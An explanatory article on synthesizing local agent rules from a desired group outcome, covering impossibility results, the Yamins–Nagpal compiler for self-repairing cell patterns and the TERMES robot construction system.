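# Deriving local rules for agents from a desired collective behavior, and the limits of doing so

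## What it means to derive local rules from a collective goal

Many systems consist of separate agents that each act on partial information, such as ants in a colony, processors in a network or robots on a building site. The result that matters is usually a property of the whole group, such as a finished wall or the same value in every copy of a database. But an engineer has to program the agents one by one, and each agent can use only what it can sense, remember or receive in a message. Deriving local rules from a collective goal means starting from a statement of the group's result and working back to the program each agent should run. Engineers have automated this derivation for some classes of goal and proved that the resulting rules work, while for other classes there are proofs that no rule of the permitted kind exists.

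### The forward and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to predict what a group will do from its agents' rules, and the inverse problem is to find rules that would produce a desired result. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, a survey of the field (Casadei, 2023), also calls these problems "local-to-global" and "global-to-local".

Suppose ten people stand on ten marks on the floor and should end up in order of height, shortest on the left. Each can see only the person on either side. One rule that works is to swap places with the person on your left if they are taller than you.

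If only one pair swaps at a time, the rule always sorts the line. Among n people, at most n(n−1)/2 pairs can stand in the wrong order, counting pairs who are not neighbors. For ten people, that is 45 pairs. A swap between neighbors changes the order of only those two people, so it lowers the number of wrongly ordered pairs by exactly one. Ten people therefore stop swapping after at most 45 swaps. At that point nobody has a taller neighbor on their left, so the whole line is in order.

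That argument solves the forward problem for one rule. It helps much less with the inverse problem. No calculation leads from the phrase "in order of height" to swapping with a neighbor, so somebody had to think of that rule. A common substitute for insight is trial and error. *Swarmrobot.org* (2011), a paper on a project to build very small robots, describes programming candidate rules into each agent, running many simulations and adjusting the rules until the desired behavior appears. This method solves the forward problem repeatedly, and it provides evidence only about the situations the engineer simulated.

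In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) used the line as a simplified model of how organs come to lie in the right order along an animal's body. In their simulation, each of 100 cells holds a number and can swap with either neighbor. These cells needed about as many swaps as the ordinary version of the same algorithm, in which one central program moves everything (the difference was not significant, p = 0.47). This is expected from the counting argument, since every swap removes one wrong pair whether a cell or the central program chooses it.

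Zhang and colleagues also sorted the line with two different rules. Under one, a cell can see everything to its left and moves left only when that part is already in order. Under the other, each cell has a target position, possibly far away, and swaps with the occupant if its own number is smaller. So the inverse problem may have several correct answers, and observing the result does not reveal which rule produced it. Vega and Nowzari (2025) illustrate this in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* with six agents moving around a circle. The six may be parts of one rigid rotating object, or things that their surroundings carry along. They may be robots with no memory and a one-bit sensor, which turn one way when another robot is in view and the other way when none is. Or they may be running a controller designed specifically to make circles.

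This matters more to a biologist, who wants to know which rules actually produced an observed pattern, than to an engineer, who can accept any rules that work. But the engineer's rules have to work from every starting point that the specification allows, and there can be many. Ten people, for example, can stand in line in 3,628,800 different orders. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) judged that finding rules for a desired outcome is generally less well understood than predicting the outcome of given rules. It also presented a case where the rules can be found: TERMES, a team of climbing robots whose rules a program generates from the structure a user asks for.

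### Terms for goals, rules and failures

A *collective specification* is a statement of what the whole group must achieve that doesn't specify what each agent does, for example, "The line ends up in order of height." A *configuration* is the state of every agent, and of any shared environment or messages in transit, at one moment. For the line, it is who stands on which mark.

A *local rule* is the program one agent runs, using only what that agent can sense, remember or be told. *Automated Global-to-Local Programming in 1-D Spatial Multi-Agent Systems* (Yamins and Nagpal, 2008) defines this exactly for agents that stay in place along a line and change their internal state. If S is the set of possible states and B<sub>r</sub> is the set of all views that reach r places to either side, a local rule is a function F: B<sub>r</sub> → S. This function is a look-up table from what an agent sees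 to the state it takes next. An agent that sees one neighbor on each side has r = 1.

*Synthesis* is the step from a collective specification to local rules. The swap rule was derived by hand, and changing the goal to "tallest in the middle" would mean deriving a new rule. A *compiler* performs synthesis automatically for a stated class of specifications, or reports that it cannot. *Programming Methodology for Biologically-Inspired Self-Assembling Systems*, by Nagpal, Kondacs and Chang, presents an early example. The user describes a shape in a geometric language, and the system compiles that description into one program for all the agents.

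Specifications usually contain two kinds of requirement. A *safety* property means that nothing forbidden ever happens, for example that no two people ever stand on the same mark. A *liveness* property means that something required eventually happens, for example that the line eventually comes into order. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction precise. A run of the system that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning of a run, because the required event may yet happen. The paper also proves that every property of a run is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

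An engineer needs both kinds of requirement. Ten people who stand still forever never break the rule about sharing a mark, so a specification containing only such prohibitions would accept a group that does nothing. A test can detect a safety violation when it happens, but it can't show that a line will never sort itself, because a line still out of order after an hour might do so later.

A *deadlock* is a configuration in which work remains but no agent's rule permits a next step. Suppose each person in line swaps places only when a neighbor asks, but the rule never has anyone ask first. A tall person and a short one can then stand side by side in the wrong order indefinitely. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property. It qualifies because a deadlock begins at a definite moment and is irreparable from then on, even though the harm is lost progress.

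### The assumptions behind every result

Whether a local rule is correct depends on what the agents are like and what can happen to them.

Local rules depend first on what the agents can sense and remember. The three sorting rules in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues require agents to see different things, from their immediate neighbors to a distant target position, so a rule that is correct for one kind of agent may be useless to another. Memory varies as much, from the circling robots that have none to agents that can store everything they have seen.

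What local rules can achieve also depends on whether agents have names. Suppose two identical people in identical surroundings always act at the same instant, and exactly one of them must step forward. A fixed rule cannot achieve this, because it makes both do the same thing. If they have different names, the rule can have whoever comes first alphabetically step forward. Coin tosses also work, since the two can keep tossing until their coins differ.

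Timing causes trouble even in the line, because a person with a taller neighbor on the left and a shorter one on the right needs to swap with both but cannot do so at the same time. In a *synchronous* system, one with known bounds on message delay and agent speed, the group can follow a common beat. On odd beats, the people on marks 1 and 2 compare heights, as do those on 3 and 4, and so on. On even beats, 2 compares with 3, and 4 with 5. Nobody has two partners at once, and n people are in order after n beats. An *asynchronous* system has no such bounds, so a person cannot tell whether a neighbor who has not replied is slow or gone.

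Agents can also be faulty. An agent with a *crash fault* stops permanently and sends no more messages. An agent with a *Byzantine fault* behaves arbitrarily, which includes sending false or inconsistent messages. In the line, a person who faints has crashed, and one who lies about their height is Byzantine. Zhang and colleagues included damaged cells in their simulation, some of which other cells could push aside and some of which were immovable. They found that the self-sorting arrays tolerated damage better than centrally controlled ones. Still, if agents can only swap with neighbors, nobody can get past an immovable one, so a tall person on the wrong side of it stays there.

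The assumptions also interact. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer varied several timing conditions in the problem of reaching agreement and found that the number of faults a system can tolerate depends on them.

### What an impossibility theorem rules out

A small change makes the line problem unsolvable. The ten people must now also sit down eventually, but nobody may sit before the whole line is in order. They act asynchronously and learn only by looking at their two neighbors. If the line starts in order, somebody must sit first, and that person has seen only two others. Now suppose the line had started with two adjacent people swapped, somewhere outside that person's view, and that these two are slow to act. The first sitter sees exactly what they saw before, so they sit down at the same point, while the line is still out of order. No rule avoids this, however much people can remember.

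*A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) collects more than 100 proofs that a group of computers cannot do some task, or cannot do it within a given resource limit. Lynch found that all of them rest on the same idea, that an agent that sees the same thing in two runs must behave the same way in both. If the task requires the agent to behave differently in the two runs, no rule can be correct.

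An impossibility proof holds only under its assumptions. If the ten people share a common beat, know how many are in the line and have enough memory to count, the sitting task becomes easy. They compare heights on alternate marks for ten beats, then sit. The best-known result of this kind, the FLP theorem, rules out guaranteed agreement in an asynchronous system where even one member may stop. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008) recounts that researchers knew how to reach agreement in a synchronous system before the theorem. Lynch observes that developers who learn that their task is impossible tend to carry on, and that this is often sensible because they can settle for a system that succeeds with high enough probability.

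People sometimes apply these theorems too broadly. *Swarmrobot.org* calls the derivation of local rules analytically unsolvable, citing Poincaré's work on the motion of several interacting bodies. But Poincaré's result concerns a particular physical system, and the swap rule is a counterexample to the general claim. Guarantees that a rule works are just as fragile. Casadei (2026), in *Macro-Programming Multi-Agent Systems*, notes that researchers often prove theorems about local rules in simplified settings, and that the theorems tend to break when someone relaxes the assumptions.

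### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A correct local rule exists for sorting by height, but not for sitting down under the assumptions above. Neither a successful simulation nor a failed search is enough to establish whether such a rule exists, because the simulation may not have included the starting points from which the rule fails, and the search may have overlooked a correct rule.

A rule may exist with no practical way to find it. Trying every look-up table soon becomes infeasible. If agents have two possible states and each sees its own state and those of two agents on each side, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible views and therefore 2<sup>32</sup> possible rules, about four billion. With three states, there are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 views and about 10<sup>116</sup> rules. These counts leave out the agents at the ends of the line, whose views are different.

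Local rules require memory, messages and time, and a small change in the wording of the goal can change how much they require. Lynch describes an example in which several processes take turns using one resource and coordinate through a single shared variable. If no process may overtake a waiting one more than a fixed number of times, n processes need a variable with at least n + 1 possible values. If the goal is only that no process waits forever, about n/2 values are enough. Lynch and her colleagues had been trying to prove that this weaker goal needed n values, and they found the n/2 algorithm while working out why their proofs kept failing.

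A proof about a local rule applies to a machine only as far as the machine senses and acts as the proof assumes. According to *Swarmrobot.org*, for example, robots that had the right local rules and could communicate still could not carry out the task "find food source" without extra work on determining where they were.

Yamins and Nagpal treat existence, construction and resource use as separate problems, and add a fourth, which is how the user can describe the desired pattern compactly. One sentence is enough to describe a line in order of height, but specifying a building or a piece of software can be a large part of the work.

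### Where the problem arose

Several fields came to these questions separately. Biologists studied how social insects build and forage without a leader. Mathematicians from Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann onward studied cellular automata, grids of identical cells that each update according to their neighbors' states, and mostly asked the forward question of what patterns a rule produces. Computer scientists studied machines that share memory or exchange messages, and proved many of the impossibility results. Roboticists borrowed ideas from animal behavior. *COME TOGETHER* (2019), a study of how groups of agents gather in one place, explains that a robot swarm could do without explicit communication if somebody can design local rules that ensure the global goal. Designing such rules is hard, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (2016) described it as still unclear when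 and how a global objective can be encoded in local rules, and how complex each agent has to be.

Groups of AI agents raise the same problem. A *language-model agent* is one whose actions and messages a large language model produces. Someone who gives a team of them a single task is writing a collective specification, usually in ordinary prose, and each member then works from its own instructions, the files it has opened and the messages it has received. Casadei (2026) counts prompts as possible, though approximate, descriptions of a system's goals, but emphasizes formal specifications and executable programs. The difference matters most for whether agents follow their rules, because a look-up table fixes what a simulated cell does next, while a prompt only makes some actions more likely. Anyone applying a guarantee or an impossibility theorem to such a team must first state what its members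 can see, how long a reply may take and what a faulty member might do.

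## A line of cells that repairs its own pattern

The compiler that Yamins and Nagpal published in 2008 takes a pattern for a line of identical cells and produces one look-up table that every cell runs. The line settles into the pattern from any starting states and returns to it after damage. Their theory also identifies which patterns allow this.

### The cells and what counts as a solution

Each cell holds one of a fixed number of states, such as 0 and 1, and sees r places to either side. This view is its *radius-r neighborhood*. Cells can tell left from right. Near an end of the line, the neighborhood is shorter on one side, so a cell there can act differently from one in the middle.

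At each time step, one cell, several cells or all of them look up their views and change state. The only condition is that every cell acts infinitely often. This covers cells that update in sync and cells that act one at a time in an unpredictable order, but it excludes crash faults. The model also assumes that a cell reads its neighbors' current states, whereas agents that exchange messages may act on old ones.

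A pattern is a set of correct lines. The pattern "1000 repeated", for example, contains 1000, 10001000, 100010001000 and so on. A rule is a *robust solution* if the line reaches a correct configuration and stays there, from every starting configuration and under every timing of this kind. The number of cells is fixed, so the requirement applies only to lengths that occur in the pattern, which in this example are the multiples of four. The definition also covers repair, because a damaged line is another starting configuration. The starting configuration doesn't affect which lines are correct, unlike in density classification, where all the cells must end up in whichever state was more common at the start.

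### Every cell has to recognize a finished line

A cell *accepts* its view if the table keeps the cell in its current state. If a rule is a robust solution for some pattern, every line whose length occurs in the pattern eventually comes to rest. Its cells continue to act, so every cell in the resting line must accept its view. For each such length, at least one line therefore consists entirely of accepted views.

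Conversely, a line in which every cell accepts its view never changes. If such a line were wrong, cells that started in it would stay wrong forever. So every line of that length in which all cells accept must be correct.

The accepted views form what Yamins and Nagpal call a *local check scheme*. This is a list of neighborhoods with two properties at every length the pattern has: at least one line passes the check in every cell, and every line that passes is correct. A pattern is *locally checkable* if it has such a list for some finite radius. The argument above proves that local checkability is necessary for a robust solution, and that the rule's radius must be at least as large as the smallest radius at which a check works. (The paper's definition also forbids passing lines at lengths the pattern lacks, but the proof does not establish that.)

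With two states, the pattern 1000 cannot be checked at radius 1. The only correct line of eight cells is 10001000, so a check must accept every view in that line. These views include a 1 at the left end beside a 0, a 0 with a 1 on its left and a 0 on its right, a 0 between two 0s, and a 0 at the right end beside another 0. The incorrect line 10000000 contains only those four views, so every cell in it would accept and the line would stay wrong.

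Radius 2 is enough for this check. The correct lines contain only eight views, shown here with the cell's own state in bold: **1**00, 1**0**00, 10**0**01, 00**0**10, 00**1**00, 01**0**00, 10**0**0 and 00**0**. Yamins (2007), in *Tutorial Notes*, draws them as a graph with an arrow between any two views that neighboring cells could have. A line passes if its views follow a path from the first view to the last. The shortest path goes straight from the second view to the seventh and spells 1000. The third to sixth views form a loop, and each trip around it adds four cells. The wrong line 10000000 fails because its third cell has the view 10**0**00, which is not on the list.

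More generally, a repeated block of q cells needs a radius of at most q/2. Yamins and Nagpal also show that if two patterns are locally checkable, so are "either one" and "the first followed by the second".

### Why no cell can find the middle

In the half pattern, the first half of the line is 1s and the second half is 0s. The only correct line of 14 cells is therefore seven 1s followed by seven 0s, and a check must accept every view in it. If cells have radius 2, no cell can see both an end of the line and the border between 1s and 0s, so every view in a line of six 1s followed by eight 0s also occurs in the correct line. Every cell in the wrong line accepts, so the line never changes.

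A larger radius doesn't help, because the same argument works with longer runs of 1s and 0s. The half pattern is therefore not locally checkable at any radius and has no robust solution. The proof doesn't depend on timing, so having the cells update in sync would not help either. Yamins extends the result to every nontrivial pattern that places a feature at a fixed fraction of the line's length.

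### Spreading correctness from the left

In the repeating pattern 1000, a correct stretch can continue in only one way, which gives a rule. The first cell becomes 1. Every other cell looks at the four cells on its left, or as many as there are. If they fit the pattern, it takes the next state, which is 1 after 1000 and 0 after 0001, 0010 or 0100. Otherwise, it keeps its own state. The second, third and fourth cells can detect the end of the line, so they can determine their exact positions.

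Suppose eight cells start as 00100010, which is the pattern shifted by two places.

| Line | Next cell to change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 00100010 | 1st | The first cell must be 1 |
| 10100010 | 3rd | A line that begins 10 continues with 0 |
| 10000010 | 5th | After 1000 comes 1 |
| 10001010 | 7th | After 0010 comes 0 |
| 10001000 | None | Every cell accepts |

At the start, the last four cells all detect a good stretch of pattern on their left, so their rules don't call for a change. Only the first cell detects an error. At each later stage, the rules call for exactly one cell to change, so the cells change in the same order under every timing.

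The general proof is by induction. Once the first j cells are correct, none of them changes again, and cell j + 1 becomes correct the next time it acts. Cells farther right may extend a wrong stretch for a while, but the correct stretch on the left keeps growing until it covers the whole line. If every cell acts at least once per round, a line of n cells is correct after at most n rounds.

### When a pattern can continue in several ways

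That rule isn't enough for a pattern made of any number of 100 blocks followed by any number of 1000 blocks. After 100, the next cell could be 1, which starts a new block, or 0, which turns the block into 1000. The right choice depends on the length of the line, and the cell that has to choose may be far from the other end.

Yamins and Nagpal's solution is for the line to search. With ten cells, and with 0 as the first choice wherever both states are legal, the search makes three attempts:

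| Attempt | Line, with spaces between blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 1000 10 | The last block does not fit |
| 2 | 100 1000 100 | The last 1000 block does not fit |
| 3 | 100 100 1000 | Complete |

They call the mechanism a self-organizing Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Here the line of cells is the tape, and the head is a special state that passes from one cell to the next. For a pattern with m states, the construction adds m + 2 states that never appear in a finished line: a forward marker, a backward marker and m memo states.

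Ten rules control these states. A cell becomes a forward marker if the cells on its left fit the pattern but its own state does not (rule 1). The cell to its right then becomes a forward marker too (rule 3), and the first cell takes the smallest state that validly continues the pattern (rule 2). This moves the marker one place to the right and leaves a correct state behind it. At the right end, the last cell takes a state that completes the pattern, if one exists, and the marker disappears (rule 4).

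If no state fits, the forward marker turns into a backward marker (rule 5). It moves left past every cell that already has its largest legal state (rule 6) and stops beside a cell with an untried option. In the first attempt above, it moves from the tenth cell back to the fifth, because the fourth cell could be 1 instead of 0.

The fifth cell now takes the memo state for 0, which records its neighbor's present state (rule 7). Because the memo matches the fourth cell's state, the fourth cell moves on to its next option, 1 (rule 8). The memo no longer matches, so the fifth cell becomes a forward marker and writing resumes (rule 9). The memo is necessary because the fourth cell might act several times before the fifth acts once, and in a pattern with more states it could otherwise skip an option.

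If a backward marker reaches the left end, it turns into a forward marker and the search restarts from the first option (rule 10). This lets the search find the right answer even when the starting configuration is already past it in the search order. A bad start may also contain several markers, but the leftmost one eventually overwrites the others.

The search goes through the legal beginnings of a line in dictionary order, so it finds a complete legal line if one exists at that length. The line stops changing only when every cell accepts. Local checkability is therefore sufficient as well as necessary for a robust solution. A pattern that cells can check at radius r has a robust solution of radius 2r + 2 with the extra states. Strings that never occur in the finished pattern, such as 11 and 111 for the pattern 1000, can replace the extra states, but this requires a larger radius.

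For some patterns, the time this search needs grows exponentially with the length of the line. Yamins describes a faster version in which the backward marker fills the cells behind it with copies of a block, aligned with the right end. A cell at a decision point can then read its position within a block, which gives the remainder when the remaining distance is divided by the block's length. If the available blocks can't produce that remainder, the marker doesn't turn around. With this change, every locally checkable pattern takes time proportional to the length of the line.

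Some patterns allow even quicker repairs. In one of Yamins's examples, the line may mix four-cell and nine-cell blocks in any order. If two surplus cells follow four four-cell blocks, those 18 cells can be regrouped into two nine-cell blocks. The repair involves only those 18 cells, however long the line is.

### Seeing farther or remembering more

Cells with more states can use a smaller radius. With four states, the line can repeat 1234 instead of 1000. Each cell then needs to see only its immediate neighbors, because its state records its place in the block.

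More generally, cells can use more states to make do with a smaller radius by storing shifted copies of the pattern. For example, a block of a 1 followed by eight 0s needs radius 4 with two states. If each cell instead stores three binary variables, for the pattern's values at its own position and three cells away in each direction, it has eight states but needs to see only its two nearest neighbors. Together, the cell and its neighbors hold the same nine values that it would have seen at radius 4.

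The trade also works in the other direction. In the repeating sequence 10111000, the eight groups of three adjacent digits in each cycle are all different. Three neighboring two-state cells can therefore encode a position in the cycle from 0 to 7, which would otherwise take one cell with eight states.

The user gives the compiler a few sample lines and a radius. The compiler lists every neighborhood of that radius in the samples and uses the list as the check scheme. If the radius is larger than the cells can manage, the compiler reduces it by adding states. It then constructs the rule. For example, the samples 100100, 10001000 and 1001000, with radius 3, are enough to specify a pattern in which copies of the block 100 are followed by copies of the block 1000.

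This input format always describes something locally checkable, but not necessarily what the user had in mind. For example, a user who wants the block 1000000 repeated might supply three copies of it. At radius 4 the compiler recovers the intended pattern, but at radius 2 cells can't count six 0s, so the result also allows other spacings. Similarly, long samples of the half pattern would produce a rule for "some 1s followed by some 0s", with the border almost anywhere.

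In *Engineering Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems*, Nagpal, Yu and Yamins describe a compiler for two-dimensional patterns that was demonstrated at the same 2008 conference. The necessity proof applies almost unchanged to other arrangements of cells, since it doesn't rely on the cells forming a line. The construction is harder to extend, because a single marker has to become a moving front.

### Earlier languages for amorphous computers

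The compiler grew out of *amorphous computing*. Abelson, Allen and colleagues define this in *Amorphous Computing* as the search for principles and languages that produce coherent behavior from vast numbers of unreliable parts with unknown, irregular and changing connections. They expected microfabrication and biology to make such parts almost free.

*Botanical Computing* (Coore, 1999) introduced an early language, the Growing Point Language. It describes a drawing through *growing points*, sites of activity that pass from one element to a neighbor and change the elements they visit. Signals from other elements attract or repel a growing point, much as light steers a shoot. A translator turns the description into identical code for every element. Coore proved that the language can draw any planar graph, meaning any network of points and lines that can be laid out without crossings. The elements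 need some initial differences. For example, one large circuit-like pattern started from two marked lines and a marked point.

In *Programmable Self-Assembly*, Nagpal (2001) applied a similar idea to a sheet of cells that can fold. In her Origami Shape Language, the user describes a shape as a series of folds. The compiler builds each fold from a few primitives, including *gradients*, which are counts that spread from a source and that each cell uses to estimate its distance from that source. The same cell program folded a cup from sheets of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 simulated cells. Nagpal found that randomly placed cells needed about 15 neighbors on average for reliable results, and that the sheet could tolerate a small amount of random cell death.

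These languages produce far more elaborate results than patterns on a line, but their guarantees are different. Nagpal's sheets rely on large numbers of cells and start with their edges and corners already marked, while a robust solution has to work from any starting configuration. Her cups also keep their proportions as the sheet grows. The half pattern requires this kind of scaling, which a robust solution with a fixed number of states cannot provide.

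### What makes proportional patterns possible

Cells can form and repair the half pattern if their memory grows with the line. In a rule from Yamins's notes, the leftmost cell takes the value 0 and every other cell takes one more than the smallest value it sees. From any start, the values settle into 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, if there are more possible values than cells. A second counter, run from the right end, lets each cell compare its distances from the two ends and take state 1 if the left end is nearer. Two ten-bit counters per cell are enough for a line of 1,000 cells.

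A fixed amount of extra memory would not be enough, because long lines would again contain wrong configurations that every cell accepts. Suppose each cell has a private memory with M possible values and sees one neighbor on each side. A run of n 1s contains n − 1 pairs of adjacent cells, and each pair can have only M<sup>2</sup> combinations of memory values. If n − 1 is larger than M<sup>2</sup>, two pairs must match. Inserting two more copies of the stretch from one matching pair to the other produces a line with too many 1s, in which every cell still has a view that occurs in the correct line. Inserting two copies keeps the total length even, so a correct line of that length exists. A million 1s therefore require about 1,000 memory values, or ten bits per cell, and the number of bits must grow in proportion to log n.

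Dolev, Gouda and Schneider (1999) proved a bound of the same order for finding the center of a network in *Memory requirements for silent stabilization*. The bound applies to *silent* algorithms, in which the stored values that neighbors can read stop changing once the system has stabilized (Blin, Feuilloley and Le Bouder, *Brief Announcement*).

Memory that grows very slowly with the length of the line may add nothing. Bousquet, Feuilloley and Zeitoun (2025), in *Complexity landscape for local certification*, studied how large a label each cell needs so that cells without names can jointly check a property of their line. In a line of n cells, labels of about log n bits are enough to check whether n belongs to any chosen set. With constant-size labels, the cells can check only what a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the line once) can check, such as whether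 n is a multiple of five. If the label size grows more slowly than log log n, the cells can check no more than they can with constant-size labels. Bousquet and colleagues had expected this gap to extend all the way to log n, but they found that checking that n is *not* a product of consecutive primes needs only about log log n bits.

The other way to get proportions is to stop requiring the rule to work from every start. *How to Color a French Flag* (Ancona, Bajwa and colleagues, 2019) studies a line of n cells that must form equal stripes of blue, white and red. All the cells but one start asleep, the cells act in synchronous rounds, and messages always arrive. If each cell counts the cells on both sides of it, the line can form exact stripes with about 3 log<sub>2</sub> n bits per cell. Approximate stripes need only about 2 log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> n bits per cell, plus a constant,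 but have a small chance of failure.

Ancona and colleagues also considered chemical signals that spread from the two ends. A cell compares the two concentrations to tell whether one end is more than twice as far away as the other. This requires no counters, but it assumes that cells can measure concentrations with unlimited precision. It also fails in two dimensions if the only sources are the four corners, because two cells in flags of different shapes can be at the same distances from their flags' four corners but need different colors.

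Their most memory-efficient method uses the same amount of memory however long the line is. As the cells wake up, they take the colors blue, white and red in rotation, so the numbers of cells of each color differ by at most one. Neighbors then swap colors on alternate beats, like the people sorting themselves by height, until each color forms a single stripe. The process takes at most 3n rounds.

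With two colors, the same method produces the half pattern but can't repair it, because swapping never changes how many cells have each color. If a finished line has 500 1s and 500 0s, and damage turns one of the 1s into a 0, the cells will sort themselves into 499 1s and 501 0s and then stop.

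## TERMES: robots that build a structure from a plan

Unlike the cells in a line, which stay in place and form a pattern from their own states, TERMES robots carry bricks and climb over the structure they are building, so gravity and traffic limit the order in which they can add bricks. The user supplies a three-dimensional picture of where the bricks should go. A compiler turns it into a map, and any number of robots can then build the structure by following the same map and fixed rules. In *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System* (2011), Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal proved that this works for structures that a single path can cover. In 2014 they extended the compiler and the proof to paths that branch and merge.

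### What a robot can do and sense

A robot can carry one brick, turn on the spot, and climb or descend a step one brick high. It can attach a brick only directly in front of itself and at its own level. It can't force a brick into a gap between two others, because that takes too much precision. It senses only nearby bricks and robots, and it can't determine how many other robots there are or what they have just built elsewhere.

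A TERMES robot knows where it is because it starts every trip over the structure at a unique seed brick, then counts the bricks it crosses and the turns it makes. Its map gives the final height of every stack, so unlike a cell with a short look-up table, the robot has the whole goal in memory. It doesn't know the current configuration.

The robots coordinate by *stigmergy*, in which agents change their shared environment and those changes affect what other agents do next. The term comes from Pierre-Paul Grassé's 1959 work on termites. In the classic account, termites add a chemical to the soil they deposit, and it attracts other termites to build in the same place. *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* cites growing evidence against this account and tests another, in which termites deposit wet soil where humid air ends. In the test,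 a robot dripped water and placed blocks where humidity fell below 75%. It extended a tunnel in still air but closed the tunnel off when a fan was blowing. TERMES doesn't depend on either account, because its robots respond only to the heights of stacks.

### From a picture to a path

Robots that add bricks wherever the plan has one can soon make the structure impossible to finish. Suppose the plan is a row of five stacks, A to E, with final heights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the seed is at A. If a robot puts a brick at C while B is empty, B becomes a gap between two bricks. If robots raise B to two bricks while C is empty, no robot can climb down from B to C.

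The 2011 method prevents this by making all robots follow one path in single file. Seen from above, the structure is a grid of sites, each with a final height. The path has to meet five conditions:

1. It starts and ends on the outer edge of the structure.
2. It visits every site exactly once.
3. The final height changes by at most one brick between consecutive sites.
4. No site lies directly between two sites that the path has already visited.
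5. No site lies directly between two sites whose final stacks are more than two bricks higher than its own.

The third condition lets robots climb the finished structure. The fourth means that no robot has to force a brick between two other bricks, and the fifth excludes corridors too narrow for a robot carrying a brick.

The compiler runs once, before construction starts. It tries each site of height 1 on the outer edge as a starting point and extends the path one site at a time. When it cannot continue without breaking a condition, it goes back to the last site with an untried option. There are only finitely many paths, so the compiler eventually finds a valid one or shows that none exists. For example, a three-brick tower standing alone fails immediately because it has no site of height 1 where robots could climb on.

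### The test before each brick

A robot collects a brick from a store, walks around the structure until it finds the seed, climbs on and follows the path. At each site, it checks that:

- the stack is below its final height;
- the next stack on the path currently has the same height as this one;
- the previous stack is currently higher than this one, or has reached its final height.

If all three are true, the robot moves to the next site and attaches its brick at the site it has just left. Otherwise it continues along the path. In the five-stack row, the robots add eight bricks to the seed in this order:

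| Brick | Heights of A–E beforehand | Goes on | Why not on an earlier stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | B | A is finished |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | C | C is lower than B |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | B | A is finished |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 | D | D is lower than C |
| 5 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 0 | C | A and B are finished |
| 6 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 | E | D is lower than C, and E is lower than D |
| 7 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 | D | D is lower than C |
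| 8 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | C | A and B are finished |

The heights could form 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations during construction, but the robots pass through only nine, including the first and last. A robot can therefore infer heights it can't detect. For example, a robot that finds three bricks at C can infer that E is finished, because D must have had two bricks before C got its third, and E must have had one before D got its second.

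### Why construction cannot get stuck

The proof has four parts. The first shows that robots never create a cliff, a step of two or more bricks on their route. A robot adds a brick only where the next stack is equally high, so the new step down is one brick. If the previous stack was higher, the new brick reduces the difference. If the previous stack was finished, the third condition on the path limits the difference to one brick.

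Robots also never leave a gap that they can't fill. Such a gap would form only if a stack rose above an unfinished stack just before it on the path. Under the test, robots can add to a stack only if the one before it is higher or finished, so this can't happen.

The third part rules out deadlock. If the test fails at an unfinished stack, either the next stack is lower, or the previous stack is unfinished and equally high. In both cases, the stack that causes the failure also needs a brick, so we can apply the test there next. Repeating this never leads back to an earlier stack, because each step forward along the path leads to a lower stack and each step backward leads to one of the same height. The process must therefore end at a stack where the test succeeds. Before the sixth brick in the table, for example, D blocks C and E blocks D, but nothing blocks E.

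Finally, robots don't interfere with each other, because the test depends only on a site and its immediate neighbors, and robots keep far enough apart that these neighborhoods don't overlap. A robot that comes up behind another waits.

Freedom from deadlock is a safety property, so it doesn't guarantee that the robots will place the last brick. To finish the structure, robots must also keep arriving with bricks and carry out each action correctly. These conditions are enough on a single path, because every robot passes every site until it finds a place for its brick.

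The guarantee is narrower than that for a self-repairing line of cells, which recovers from any configuration. Werfel and colleagues showed a robot finishing a structure while someone added and removed bricks, but those changes were consistent with the building rules. The basic rules have no step for removing a misplaced brick.

### Branching paths

A single path can't cover a T-shaped wall one brick wide, because a robot that reaches the end of one arm would have to cross the same sites again to reach another. Paths that split and merge make such shapes possible. In 2011, the researchers drew the branching maps by hand. The 2014 compiler produces them automatically by assigning a direction of travel between every two neighboring sites.

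A valid map has no loops, and every site lies on a climbable route from the seed to an exit. Every unbroken row of bricks must also grow outward from one place, because a row that grew inward from both ends would leave a gap in the middle. So when the compiler chooses a direction between two sites, it extends that direction to the end of the row. If this creates a loop or cuts off a site, the compiler goes back and tries another choice.

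The robot now applies the same conditions to every site that leads into the current one, which must be higher or finished, and to every site that the current one leads to, which must be equally high. The second condition doesn't apply if the final heights of the two stacks differ by more than one brick, because robots never cross directly between such stacks. The deadlock proof still works, but it now depends on the ban on loops, without which several equally high stacks in a circle could each block the next.

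The map sets traffic rules for the robots but doesn't schedule their work. Robots choose at random where paths split, so two teams can add the same bricks in different orders and still finish with identical structures. Because the choices are random, the robots will eventually try every branch with probability 1, but no fixed number of trips guarantees that they have.

### How long construction takes

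If a structure with a single path contains N bricks, the path has at least 2√N − 1 sites, rounded up, and at most N, which it reaches when the structure is flat. The five-stack row has the shortest possible path for its nine bricks, with 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 sites.

Let L be the time a robot needs to fetch a brick and return, measured in steps along the path. One robot makes about N trips, so the total time is between order N(√N + L) and order N(N + L). If N robots never get in each other's way, they can deliver bricks in a continuous line, and the time falls to order N + L. This is the ideal case, because real robots share one entrance and one store of bricks.

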